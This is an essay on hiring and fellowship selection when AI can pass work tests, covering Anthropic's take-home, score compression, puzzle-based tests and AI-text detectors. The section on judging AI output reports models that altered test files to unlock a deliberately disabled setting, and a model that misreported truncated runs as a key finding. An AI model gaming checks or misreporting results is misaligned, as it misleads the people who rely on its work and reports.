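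Candidates had four hours, because a 50-minute interview leaves little time to understand an unfamiliar system or build debugging tools. The first version contained a bug they had to find before starting. Hume didn't want the result to depend on a single insight, and he made the problem deep enough that strong candidates wouldn't finish, so that scores would spread widely.

Anthropic bans AI in take-homes by default, but Hume allowed it in this one. He expected long problems to be hard for AI to complete, so candidates could use it as they would on the job and still have to show their own skills.

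About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance team. One person in the first batch scored far above everyone else, and soon after joining he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic might have passed them over based on their CVs. These are a manager's examples of successes, with no reported correlation between test scores and job performance, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. But the test closely resembled the job, unlike the general coding test that MATS used.

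### How Claude caught up

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model to threaten the take-home. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole test to Claude Code. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost everyone's four-hour result. The test could still identify the strongest candidates, but it said little about the rest. (A live interview question that Hume wrote in 2023 had already fallen, the first half to Claude 3 Opus and the second to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic still uses it, because its other live questions are no more resistant.)

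Hume found the point at which Claude Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. That version's starting code needed 18,532 cycles, about an eighth of what the slowest starting code needs, according to notes Anthropic (2026) later released with the test. He added features to the chip and removed its extra processor cores, since Claude had already solved that part. He also cut the time to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying applications by weeks. The shorter test suited candidates but weakened the original reason for allowing AI, which was that long problems are harder for AI.

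The second version lasted several months. Then Hume watched an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 reach the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped at an apparent limit on how fast the chip's memory could deliver data, which most people also conclude is the limit.

*Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, an engineer's analysis of the released test, shows why. The program looks up values in the tree 512 times, fetching eight values each time, and the chip can load two values per cycle. That is 4,096 loads, or at least 2,048 cycles. Claude Opus 4's best result was 2,164, just above this apparent limit.

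The program can get around this because there is little to look up near the top of the tree. Every value starts at the same root, so the program can load the root once and keep it. One level down there are only two possible nodes, so it can keep both and select between them. Replacing 280 of the 512 lookups in this way leaves 232, which need only 928 cycles of loading.

Hume gave Claude one hint, the cycle count that was possible. Claude then found the trick, and by the end of the two hours it had matched the best score any person had achieved in that time. That person had relied heavily on Claude 4, the previous generation of the model.

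### The cycle counts

Anthropic then released the old test as an open challenge, with the slowest starting code and no time limit, and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a CV. Other people have since run newer models on it. Paradigm, an investment firm that hosts a leaderboard, lists several of these runs in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro reports another, in which a system repeatedly prompted Gemini 3 Pro to modify earlier programs.

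| Who or what | Time | Cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 30 minutes | 2,160 | Dmytro |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 | Paradigm |
| Best human result in the timed test | 2 hours | About 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | Not given | 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, test harness | 2 hours | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, test harness | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | Hume |
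| Claude Opus 4.5, test harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | Many hours | 1,363 | Hume |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 | Paradigm |

A harness here is software that keeps a model working on a problem for longer and more systematically than an ordinary session would.

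Claude Fable 5 took four hours, the time limit of the original test, and its program runs in 44% fewer cycles than the best one a human wrote in two hours. Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs and that others may not reproduce them. The newer models may also have benefited from the explanations and solutions people have been publishing since January. Even so, nobody could now use this test to rank candidates who can use AI.

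It is unclear whether people with unlimited time can still beat 999 cycles. Anthropic said in January that the best human solution was substantially better than 1,363 cycles but wouldn't say by how much.

### Why the scores bunch together

Amira, Ben, Chloe and Dmitri, the four imaginary candidates, scored 80, 65, 50 and 35 without AI. Suppose each also has an AI do the test and submits the better result. If the AI alone scores 70, their scores become 80, 70, 70 and 70. The test still separates Amira from the others but can't distinguish the other three. If a better model scores 85, all four get 85.

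The rule is:

submitted score = the higher of (own score, AI-alone baseline)

When candidates' own scores follow a bell curve, it has these effects:

| AI-alone baseline | Candidates tied at the baseline | Standard deviation, as a share of the original | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1 | 0.33 |
| At the human average | 50% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| One standard deviation above it | 84% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
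| Two standard deviations above it | 98% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The figures in the last column are calculated from 0.33, the average that Sackett and colleagues found for work tests, on the assumption that performance rises steadily with unaided skill.

Marking error makes candidates even harder to separate, because it stays the same size when the spread of scores shrinks. Suppose scores originally have a standard deviation of 15 points and marking error has a standard deviation of 5. With a baseline one standard deviation above average, the standard deviation of real differences between candidates falls to about 4 points, so most of the variation in the marks is now error.

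The ties matter more when an organisation wants to select more people. Suppose a fellowship with 2,200 applicants and 120 places relied on this one test. If the baseline were one standard deviation above average, about 350 people would score above the tie, enough to fill every place. At two standard deviations, only about 50 would, and the other 70 places would go to people the test couldn't tell apart. Hume could tolerate Claude Opus 4 because he was looking for a few exceptional engineers. A program that wants the best tenth of its applicants would have this problem at a lower baseline.

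A badly chosen scale can also compress scores. *CORAL* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents that uses the released test as one of its tasks, scores the starting program's 147,734 cycles as 0 and 1,363 cycles as 1, with a linear scale between them. Claude Opus 4 would get 0.995 on this scale and the best two-hour human 0.997, although the human's program is 21% faster. A selector should compare ratios of cycle counts instead.

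The rule's biggest omission is that candidates can improve on the AI's work instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Hume's two-hour record holder did this, with a solution that needed 17% fewer cycles than the best one Claude Opus 4 produced alone in many hours. If everyone starts from the AI's answer, scores can spread out again according to how much each candidate adds. This requires the AI's answer to leave room for improvements that candidates can find within the time limit.

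The rule also gives the AI a single fixed score, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in a casual session and 1,579 in two hours with a harness. Some candidates who delegated everything would therefore do better than others because they had a better setup or paid for more computing, and a selector could easily mistake this for programming skill.

### Neither a ban nor a higher bar

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He expected a ban to be hard to enforce, and he also objected to it in principle. People at Anthropic still do vital work with AI available, so he thought he should be able to find a test that let them distinguish themselves under the same conditions.

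Others suggested keeping the test and passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. Hume objected that Claude was too fast for this to work. People typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, and Claude had reached the old pass mark in under an hour. A candidate who tried to steer Claude would always be behind, working out what it had just done, and might do best by not intervening.

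That is a good objection to a higher bar in a two-hour test. It matters less if the test is longer or candidates already know the material, because they can question the AI's first decision before it makes many more. Hume wrote a new test. Nine months later, Rieseberg faced a similar problem elsewhere in Anthropic and gave up on coding interviews.

### From a real problem to a strange one

His first attempt used a realistic problem, one of the harder ones he had solved at Anthropic. The task was to turn rows of data into columns on a chip without causing "bank conflicts". Such a chip divides its memory into banks, each of which can handle only one request at a time. If all the numbers in a column are in the same bank, the chip has to fetch them one after another. A common fix is to shift each row one place further than the row before it, so that the numbers in a column fall in different banks.

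Claude helped Hume build the test in under a day, but Claude Opus 4.5 then solved it in a way Hume hadn't thought of, by rearranging the whole calculation so that it didn't need to transpose the data. Hume ruled out that approach because it wouldn't have worked in the real case. Claude couldn't find the best solution at first, but it did when he let it think for longer.

Hume had worked out his solution from first principles, but engineers have struggled with the same problem on many kinds of chip, so Claude had a lot of training data to draw on. Other realistic tests are likely to have this weakness, because many people have done the typical tasks of a job and some of them will have written about it.

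Hume made his second attempt deliberately strange. He wrote a set of puzzles like those in Zachtronics games, where players program tiny machines with very few instructions and almost no memory. He asked candidates to solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible.

Programmers need unusual tricks for this. Suppose a machine can store only one number and has to count to ten while also tracking whether someone has pressed a button. The count takes up the stored number, but the programmer can write the counting loop twice and have the machine jump to the second copy when someone presses the button. The copy that is running then shows whether someone has pressed the button. This would be bad style in ordinary programming, so training on ordinary programs does little to teach a model the trick.

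Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it. He wrote more and checked that colleagues who had spent less time on the puzzles than he had could still beat Claude. He supplied no debugging tools, and part of what he wants to see is whether candidates add a few print statements or have an AI build a proper debugger in minutes. The new test has many separate puzzles, so a bad hour on one of them should also lower a candidate's score less.

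Hume reports that scores on the puzzles match the quality of candidates' past work well, and that one of his most capable colleagues beat every candidate. The match is reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the scores add much to what a CV already shows. He had valued the original test partly because it helped him find people with little on their CVs. He also regretted losing that test's resemblance to the job, and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

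### Whether the puzzles have lasted

Hume also wondered how long the puzzles would keep working, and neither he nor Anthropic seems to have published a later score for them. The version of his post on Anthropic's research pages, *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), was last modified on 18 October 2026 and still mentions three iterations of the test. This is little evidence that the third still works, since companies often change a test without updating an old blog post.

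Models' results on other unfamiliar tasks suggest that the original puzzles probably can't separate candidates well if AI is allowed. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts models in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently they learn to solve them. On 24 July 2026, the best score was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which was available by October. The model also beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of the levels.

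Unfamiliar hardware is no longer a safe choice for a test either. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) describes AI agents that learned to program a new AI accelerator. They made three programs about nine times faster on average, bringing each within 11–25% of its estimated best possible time.

People still outperform AI models in some new settings. Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game, came out in 2026, so models were trained on less material about it than about the original. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting, while top players win about 95%. But those players are some of the best in the world and have hundreds of hours of practice, whereas a selector needs to tell ordinary applicants apart in an afternoon.

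Anthropic can at least try its puzzles on each new Claude model before release and replace any that the model solves. But a fellowship gets the new model on the same day as its applicants, perhaps in the middle of a testing round.

### Longer and harder tests

Elicit calls the constant rewriting of take-home tests a "treadmill problem". One of its staff wrote a new test in 2025, then Claude Opus 4.5 came out and more or less solved it on the first attempt. Elicit concluded that it shouldn't keep setting tasks slightly beyond what models can comfortably do.

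Some tasks are still well beyond AI agents. *KernelShift* (2026) compared agents with existing human code on 79 small programs for one family of chips. Where the human version was only 1.3 times faster than plain code, the agents' code was typically six times as fast as the human version. But where experts had made the code 25 to 29 times faster, agents reached only 57–69% of the experts' speed. Few applicants could match such experts in two hours, though, and Hume had also feared that a test hard enough to stop Claude would be impossible for people in the time allowed.

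More time gives people a chance to understand the problem and notice what the AI has missed. Nanda's long research task has this advantage. In January, Hume still thought experts did better than AI when working over long periods.

That edge is shrinking in many kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5%, when the index came out in October 2025, to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. On another benchmark, agents spend up to several weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch, and the best model had scored 56% by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

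These figures leave room for people to do better, but mostly on projects that take days or weeks. A fellowship can't ask hundreds of unpaid applicants to do projects that long, but it could ask a paid shortlist. METR's in-person trial of about two days is a reasonable model.

### Judging what the AI produced

The open challenge accidentally tested whether people check an AI's work. On the first day, every solution Anthropic received that took fewer than 1,300 cycles was invalid, because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In Anthropic's example, a model finds code for several processor cores in the simulator and writes a program that uses them. When this brings no improvement, the model finds a setting that limits the chip to one core and "fixes" it, although Anthropic had set that limit on purpose.

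The people who submitted these solutions either hadn't looked at what the model had changed or hadn't understood it. Anthropic's notes now include a one-line command that shows any change to the test files. A selector who ranked candidates only by cycle count would have put these people first, but one who asked them to show that their results were valid would have learned something useful about them.

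This sort of checking is close to what Anthropic's performance engineers now do. Hume says their work includes hard debugging, designing systems, finding ways to verify that those systems work, and simplifying Claude's code. He thinks these skills are difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

The difficulty comes partly from how tests are scored. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes an August 2026 project in which Claude took part in every discussion thread. It states that "Once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster," so the team kept looking for more things to measure. A test with an exact automatic score gives Claude the same advantage, since it can try something, check the score and try again. Organisations like such tests because they are cheap and fair to mark, but AI will probably master them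 first.

Epoch AI's studies of its own work support this. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks. The models had about the context a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the marking criteria on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on designing experiments and other work that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

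Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, which again fell short. In research, they recycled existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also favored their own output over better work by people. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so if the marking in the two rounds is comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month.

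One mistake from the October study would make a good exercise. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could generate) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A fellowship could give applicants a write-up like this with the run records, let them use an AI assistant, and ask whether they believe the conclusion. A good applicant would open some of the failed runs and see that they all stopped at the limit. The applicant could then confirm the cause by rerunning them with a higher limit to see whether the answers appeared.

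One such exercise would depend too much on a single insight, so the fellowship might set ten short ones. Some of the write-ups should be sound, or applicants could score well by objecting to everything. Before using the exercises, the fellowship should give all ten to the best available assistant. If it gets six right every time, those six will hardly separate applicants who use it, and comparisons between them will depend mostly on the other four. Four right-or-wrong questions allow only five possible scores, so the fellowship would need to write more exercises or mark the reasoning as well.

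Questions about judgement may not separate candidates if the test allows AI. The applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI did about as well on its research-taste test as the best group. MATS hasn't published a score for AI alone, and some of the flagged applicants may have been very good. But if a model can score that well on its own, allowing AI would have let most of the 393 applicants score as well as the top 55.

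Measuring how well the AI does alone would have settled this, and it costs little. Dmytro's whole experiment with Gemini cost $9. A program should do several runs, because scores vary, and in some of them a capable person should set up the assistant without giving it ideas about the problem. Some runs should also tell the model that a better answer exists, because that hint was enough to get Claude Opus 4.5 past the memory limit and any applicant could type it.

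## Whether a ban can be enforced fairly

If a program can't write a test that AI will fail, it can ban AI instead, but some applicants will use it anyway. Any it misses take places from honest applicants, and if it checks carelessly, it will accuse people who did their own work. MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 round has figures on both a test and thousands of written answers.

### The 24 flagged tests

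The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on its research-taste test averaged 64.24, almost the same as the top tier, so selecting on scores alone would have rewarded them. MATS doesn't explain how it identified them. If it flagged people partly because their answers were suspiciously good, that would have raised the group's average, and others who used AI less successfully may have gone unnoticed in the lower tiers.

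Streams ranked only three of the 24 flagged applicants, and all three received an offer or a place on the waiting list. These numbers are too small to support MATS's conclusion that streams discounted the scores. Three out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 32%, a range that includes the 27% rate for other test-takers. If streams had treated the flagged applicants like everybody else, they would have ranked three or fewer about 8% of the time.

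The top tier's rate was 47%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that big. But streams also had essays, CVs and references, and the flagged applicants may have been weaker in those. Test scores were only loosely related to rankings, whether or not an applicant was flagged. To find out whether streams discounted the scores, MATS would need to compare flagged applicants with unflagged ones who had similar scores and applications, and 24 people are too few for that comparison.

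### What a detector found in the essays

MATS also ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, an AI-text detector. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram scored at 0.9 or above, where 1 means almost certainly AI-generated. High scorers did slightly worse, but the scores only weakly predicted which applicants streams ranked (AUC 0.574). On the question that most people answered, streams ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants with flagged answers and 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answers scored zero.

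Reviewers may have marked down text that sounded like AI, or the text may have been worse. MATS acknowledges that it can't tell which from its data. It also warns that a high score "is not a confession" and that false positives occur, especially among non-native writers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit.

The 37% is therefore not a rate of cheating. *MATS fellow selection* describes the penalty for detected text as implicit and recommends a more explicit policy, on the grounds that it would deter AI use and be fairer. MATS now publishes a ban and threatens to disqualify applicants who break it, but its FAQ doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be or whether an accused applicant can respond.

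The expected number of false accusations depends on the detector's error rate. Pangram analysed 5,004 answers. If people had written all of them without AI, a detector that wrongly flags 1 human text in 10,000 would probably have flagged at most one, while a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 100 would have flagged about 50. Pangram flagged about 1,400, so even at the worse rate most of its flags would be correct. But 50 false flags could mean that nearly 50 people are wrongly disqualified, in a round with about 120 offers.

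How strongly a flag indicates AI use also depends on how many applicants use AI. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 300 of 1,000 applicants used AI, it would flag 270 correctly and 7 wrongly. If only 10 did, it would flag 9 correctly and about 10 wrongly. A flag is therefore weaker evidence when a ban deters more people from using AI. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) gives a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000 for Pangram's internal audits. At that rate, the group with 10 AI users would produce about one false flag in ten rounds.

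### How accurate detectors are

Independent tests suggest that Pangram's error rate on ordinary prose is well below 1%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including 192 from CVs, and on AI versions of the same passages. Pangram almost never mislabeled either kind. It was the only one of the four that could keep false positives to 0.5% and still catch nearly all the AI text.

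In a newer test by Epoch AI in June 2026, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 passages that people had written before 2022, while Originality.ai flagged 19. This is a good result for Pangram, but a sample of this size shows only that its true false positive rate is probably below about 0.6%. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take around 30,000 passages.

Detectors are less reliable at showing that someone did not use AI. In Epoch AI's test, they caught nearly all the AI text from simple prompts but missed 10–18% of the AI text meant to be harder to recognise. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 96% or more of the AI text that had been run through software designed to disguise it. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to a different disguise, so such results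 can change quickly.

The computer scientist Patrick Traynor, whose team also tested commercial detectors, thinks detectors shouldn't decide cases at all. "People's careers are on the line here," he says in the University of Florida's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026).

The position-paper track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has used an AI detector, Pangram, to decide cases. The track required authors to write their papers largely themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers first tested Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it rated none of them as even half AI-generated. The track then rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without a normal right of appeal (NeurIPS, 2026). For another 123, it let authors defend themselves with a version history showing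 their work before and after they used AI.

A fellowship could repeat the trial run if it has kept applications from before ChatGPT. It could also adopt the appeal process, but should offer it to everyone it plans to disqualify, because an applicant's career is at stake and checking a document's version history takes little time.

### Editing and second languages

Karr and colleagues tested what happens when an author asks a model to improve a finished text. They had Gemini rewrite 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013–2015, but it flagged 64% of the rewritten versions from that period and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% of the rewritten versions from the same two periods.

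These edits weren't all light, because the instructions allowed Gemini to reword freely. When NeurIPS asked a model only to proofread or lightly copy-edit ten passages, Pangram didn't flag any of them. So Pangram probably won't flag an applicant's text if a model only corrected the commas, but it easily could if the applicant asked the model to make a paragraph read better.

Such a flag is correct in that a model wrote many of the words, which may well violate MATS's rule. But it doesn't show who had the ideas, and a reviewer who concludes that AI did the thinking would be wrong about many applicants.

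Some detectors also flag work that people wrote in a second language without AI help. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native writers, but hardly any essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors flagged predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably.

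Those detectors are now old, but results still depend heavily on which one is used. Park, Jeong and Kim (*Style as a Confound*, 2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On texts from before ChatGPT, one detector flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none. Professional human editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

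Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram, and neither Epoch AI nor Karr and colleagues looked separately at people writing in a second language. MATS could fill this gap by running Pangram on old applications from non-native writers.

Short answers may add to the problem. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. (The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI.) One successful MATS applicant's answers to stream questions averaged about 320 words, so many answers must fall below that length. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram performed well even on passages under 50 words, but *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that detectors in general get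 much worse on short responses.

### Why prose detectors say little about code

Prose detectors rely on there being many ways to express the same thought, and code offers far fewer. Nearly every Python programmer who wants to repeat something ten times writes "for i in range(10)", and so does every model. A work test narrows the choice further, because everyone is solving the same problem and often has to use the same function names.

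Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested detectors on 18 human-written programs and on AI solutions to the same problems. GPTZero, which flagged no human prose in Epoch AI's test, classified code correctly only 52–58% of the time. Its scores imply that it labelled 15 of the 18 human programs as AI. Two detectors built for code did worse, labelling almost everything as AI. They were right half the time only because half the programs in each comparison were written by AI.

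A general language model, GPT-5-mini, did best when Djire simply asked it who had written each program. It was right 76–96% of the time, depending on which AI had written the code. But Djire's sample included only 18 human programs. If all 924 people who took MATS's coding test for cohort 9.0 had been honest, even a 5% false positive rate would have meant wrongly accusing about 46 of them.

Larger studies have found similar problems. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven prose detectors on code and found that they tended to either miss a lot of AI code or flag a lot of human code. *AICD Bench* (2026) reports that code detectors do poorly on models and programming languages they weren't trained on, which is a serious weakness because applicants can use newly released models. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) found that the false-alarm rate for the worst programming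 language was about ten times the overall rate, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human code overall could wrongly flag 10% of human code in one language.

Testing companies therefore watch how people work as well as what they submit. Of the coding tests CodeSignal flagged in 2025, 35% showed people frequently looking away from the screen and 23% showed complex solutions typed with few pauses or corrections, but honest people do these things too. The applicant yeedrag practised for MATS's coding test, got full marks and finished early. Someone that well prepared might type long stretches without stopping. CodeSignal's *Using Suspicion Score* calls the company's automatic score a starting point for further conversations, and the score isn't reliable enough to be used for much more than that.

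### Supervising, meeting, questioning or trusting applicants

If a program can't tell from the finished work who used AI, it can change the conditions of the test:

| Method | Cost | Privacy | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour rule | Almost none | No intrusion | Misses anyone who ignores it |
| Remote supervision | A fee, and staff time to review flags | Often records the applicant's face, voice and screen at home | Flags innocent behaviour; misses some cheating |
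| In-person test | Travel, rooms and supervisors | Little need for recording | Shuts out people who can't travel |
| Live follow-up | Interviewers' time | An ordinary conversation | Penalises nerves; rewards fluent talkers |

Honour rules used to work better than one might expect. In spring 2020, researchers compared in-person and unsupervised online exams for nearly 2,000 students in 18 classes and found very similar scores, according to SciTechDaily's *Defying expectations, researchers find little evidence of cheating with online unsupervised exams*. Students could look things up, but that doesn't help much with a question they don't understand, whereas a language model can answer it for them. In Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), Louis Hickman, a psychologist who studies AI at work, says he expects that "few, if any, unproctored tests will remain safe".

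Most applicants may still follow the rules. Podium's *Many cheat, few succeed* estimates from more than 106,000 test sessions that about one in five unsupervised candidates show signs of trying to cheat, but only about one in 20 gain much from it. These figures are rough because Podium sells assessments and behavioural signs can mislead.

Telling people about enforcement seems to help. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* (Reagle), a teacher reports that detected AI prose in students' reading responses fell from 42% to 6% in the semester when the teacher announced Pangram checks, asked for version histories and gave zeros for AI-written work. The teacher doesn't know how many students stopped using AI and how many got better at hiding it. MATS's more explicit rule could have a similar effect, with the same uncertainty.

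Remote supervision is the usual way to enforce a ban on a coding test, but it is intrusive. CodeSignal records video, audio and screen activity for the whole session. HackerRank's *Evaluate Integrity Signals for Flagged Candidates at Scale in Proctor Mode* describes screenshots and alerts for extra faces, which a roommate could easily trigger. HackerRank tells reviewers to check the screenshots before drawing conclusions, which takes time because flags are common. CodeSignal's *Prevent and detect cheating in recruiting* reports that 35% of supervised tests were flagged in 2025. At that rate, staff would have had over 300 sessions to review for MATS's 924 test-takers.

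In-person tests give the clearest results, but they make sense only for a shortlist. Of the people who took MATS's research-taste test, 231 were invited by at least one stream to go further. At $500 each for travel, bringing them all to Berkeley or London would cost about $115,000, and some couldn't get a visa in time.

A cheaper method is to have shortlisted people take a short supervised version of a test they have already done at home, and compare the scores. Even honest people will score lower on average the second time, because those who make a shortlist were often lucky the first time. A moderate drop is therefore not evidence of cheating. For example, if scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, people who scored two standard deviations above the mean at home will, on average, score only 1.4 above it on the supervised test.

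Live questions about an applicant's own work are probably the most useful check a fellowship can make for the time they take. MATS's OpenAI stream gave one applicant a 25-minute interview, in which they presented a paper sent the day before and answered questions about their written answers. Interviewing all 231 people for that long would take about 96 hours, divided among many mentors who often hold interviews anyway. But honest applicants can struggle with these questions too. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, the applicant recalls being unprepared when the interviewer brought up one of those written answers, and still got the place. Interviewers should look for applicants who can't reconstruct their own reasoning even with help, rather than those who have forgotten the details.

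The ERA research fellowship gets some of this benefit without an interviewer. Applicants see a question, have 30 seconds to think, and then record a five-minute answer, according to yeedrag, who liked ERA's process best of the seven.

### How an unenforced ban harms honest applicants

Suppose 1,000 people take an unsupervised test for 100 places on a shortlist. If everyone obeys the ban, each has a 10% chance on average. Now suppose one applicant in 20 uses AI, and all 50 of them score above the cutoff. They take half the places, and the average chance for the 950 honest applicants falls to about 5%.

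Honest applicants lose these places because they obey the rule. Applicants who suspect this have a reason to break it too, so the problem can grow from one round to the next.

Even imperfect enforcement makes honest applicants much better off as a group. If the program catches 25 of the 50 shortlisted applicants who broke the ban, honest applicants get 75 places instead of 50. If it also wrongly disqualifies 1% of honest applicants, that is nine or ten people, only about one of whom would have made the shortlist.

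That calculation leaves out the harm of a false accusation, which is worse than an ordinary rejection and could spread in a field this small. yeedrag reused a MATS coding score and references for the Astra Fellowship. If programs also shared flags, one detector's mistake could count against an applicant twice. A program can avoid much of this harm by using a flag only as a reason to ask questions, and by not sharing it until someone has heard the applicant's side.

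### What breaking the rule reveals

Defenders of a ban can reply that it is useful even if it is hard to enforce, because breaking it is evidence about a candidate's honesty. Safety researchers may work with confidential information or unreleased models, and a mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week has to trust the fellow's account of most experiments. Someone who cheats to get a place may also hide a result that spoils a paper. On this view, MATS learned something more important about the 24 flagged applicants from the flags than from their scores.

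This is a good reason to take proven violations seriously, but not to have a ban that nobody enforces, because then the program doesn't learn who broke it. People who cheat without being noticed look both able and honest. If enforcement relies on a detector alone, it will tend to catch people who used a model to tidy their English and didn't try to hide it, which is hardly a sign of bad character.

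A violation is also weak evidence if the rule was unclear. An applicant who used Grammarly on an essay may not have thought of it as a language model. Lying when asked directly is much stronger evidence. Reagle's teacher gave zeros for AI-written work, but referred students to the university's conduct office only if they lied about it.

A program can tell applicants beforehand which uses of AI it will accept, then ask them to state what they used, if any. People will answer honestly only if disclosing their use doesn't leave them worse off than staying silent. NeurIPS used thresholds that favored disclosure. It rejected 22 papers with Pangram scores of at least 50% because their authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it, while authors who had disclosed their use generally faced rejection only at 80% or more.
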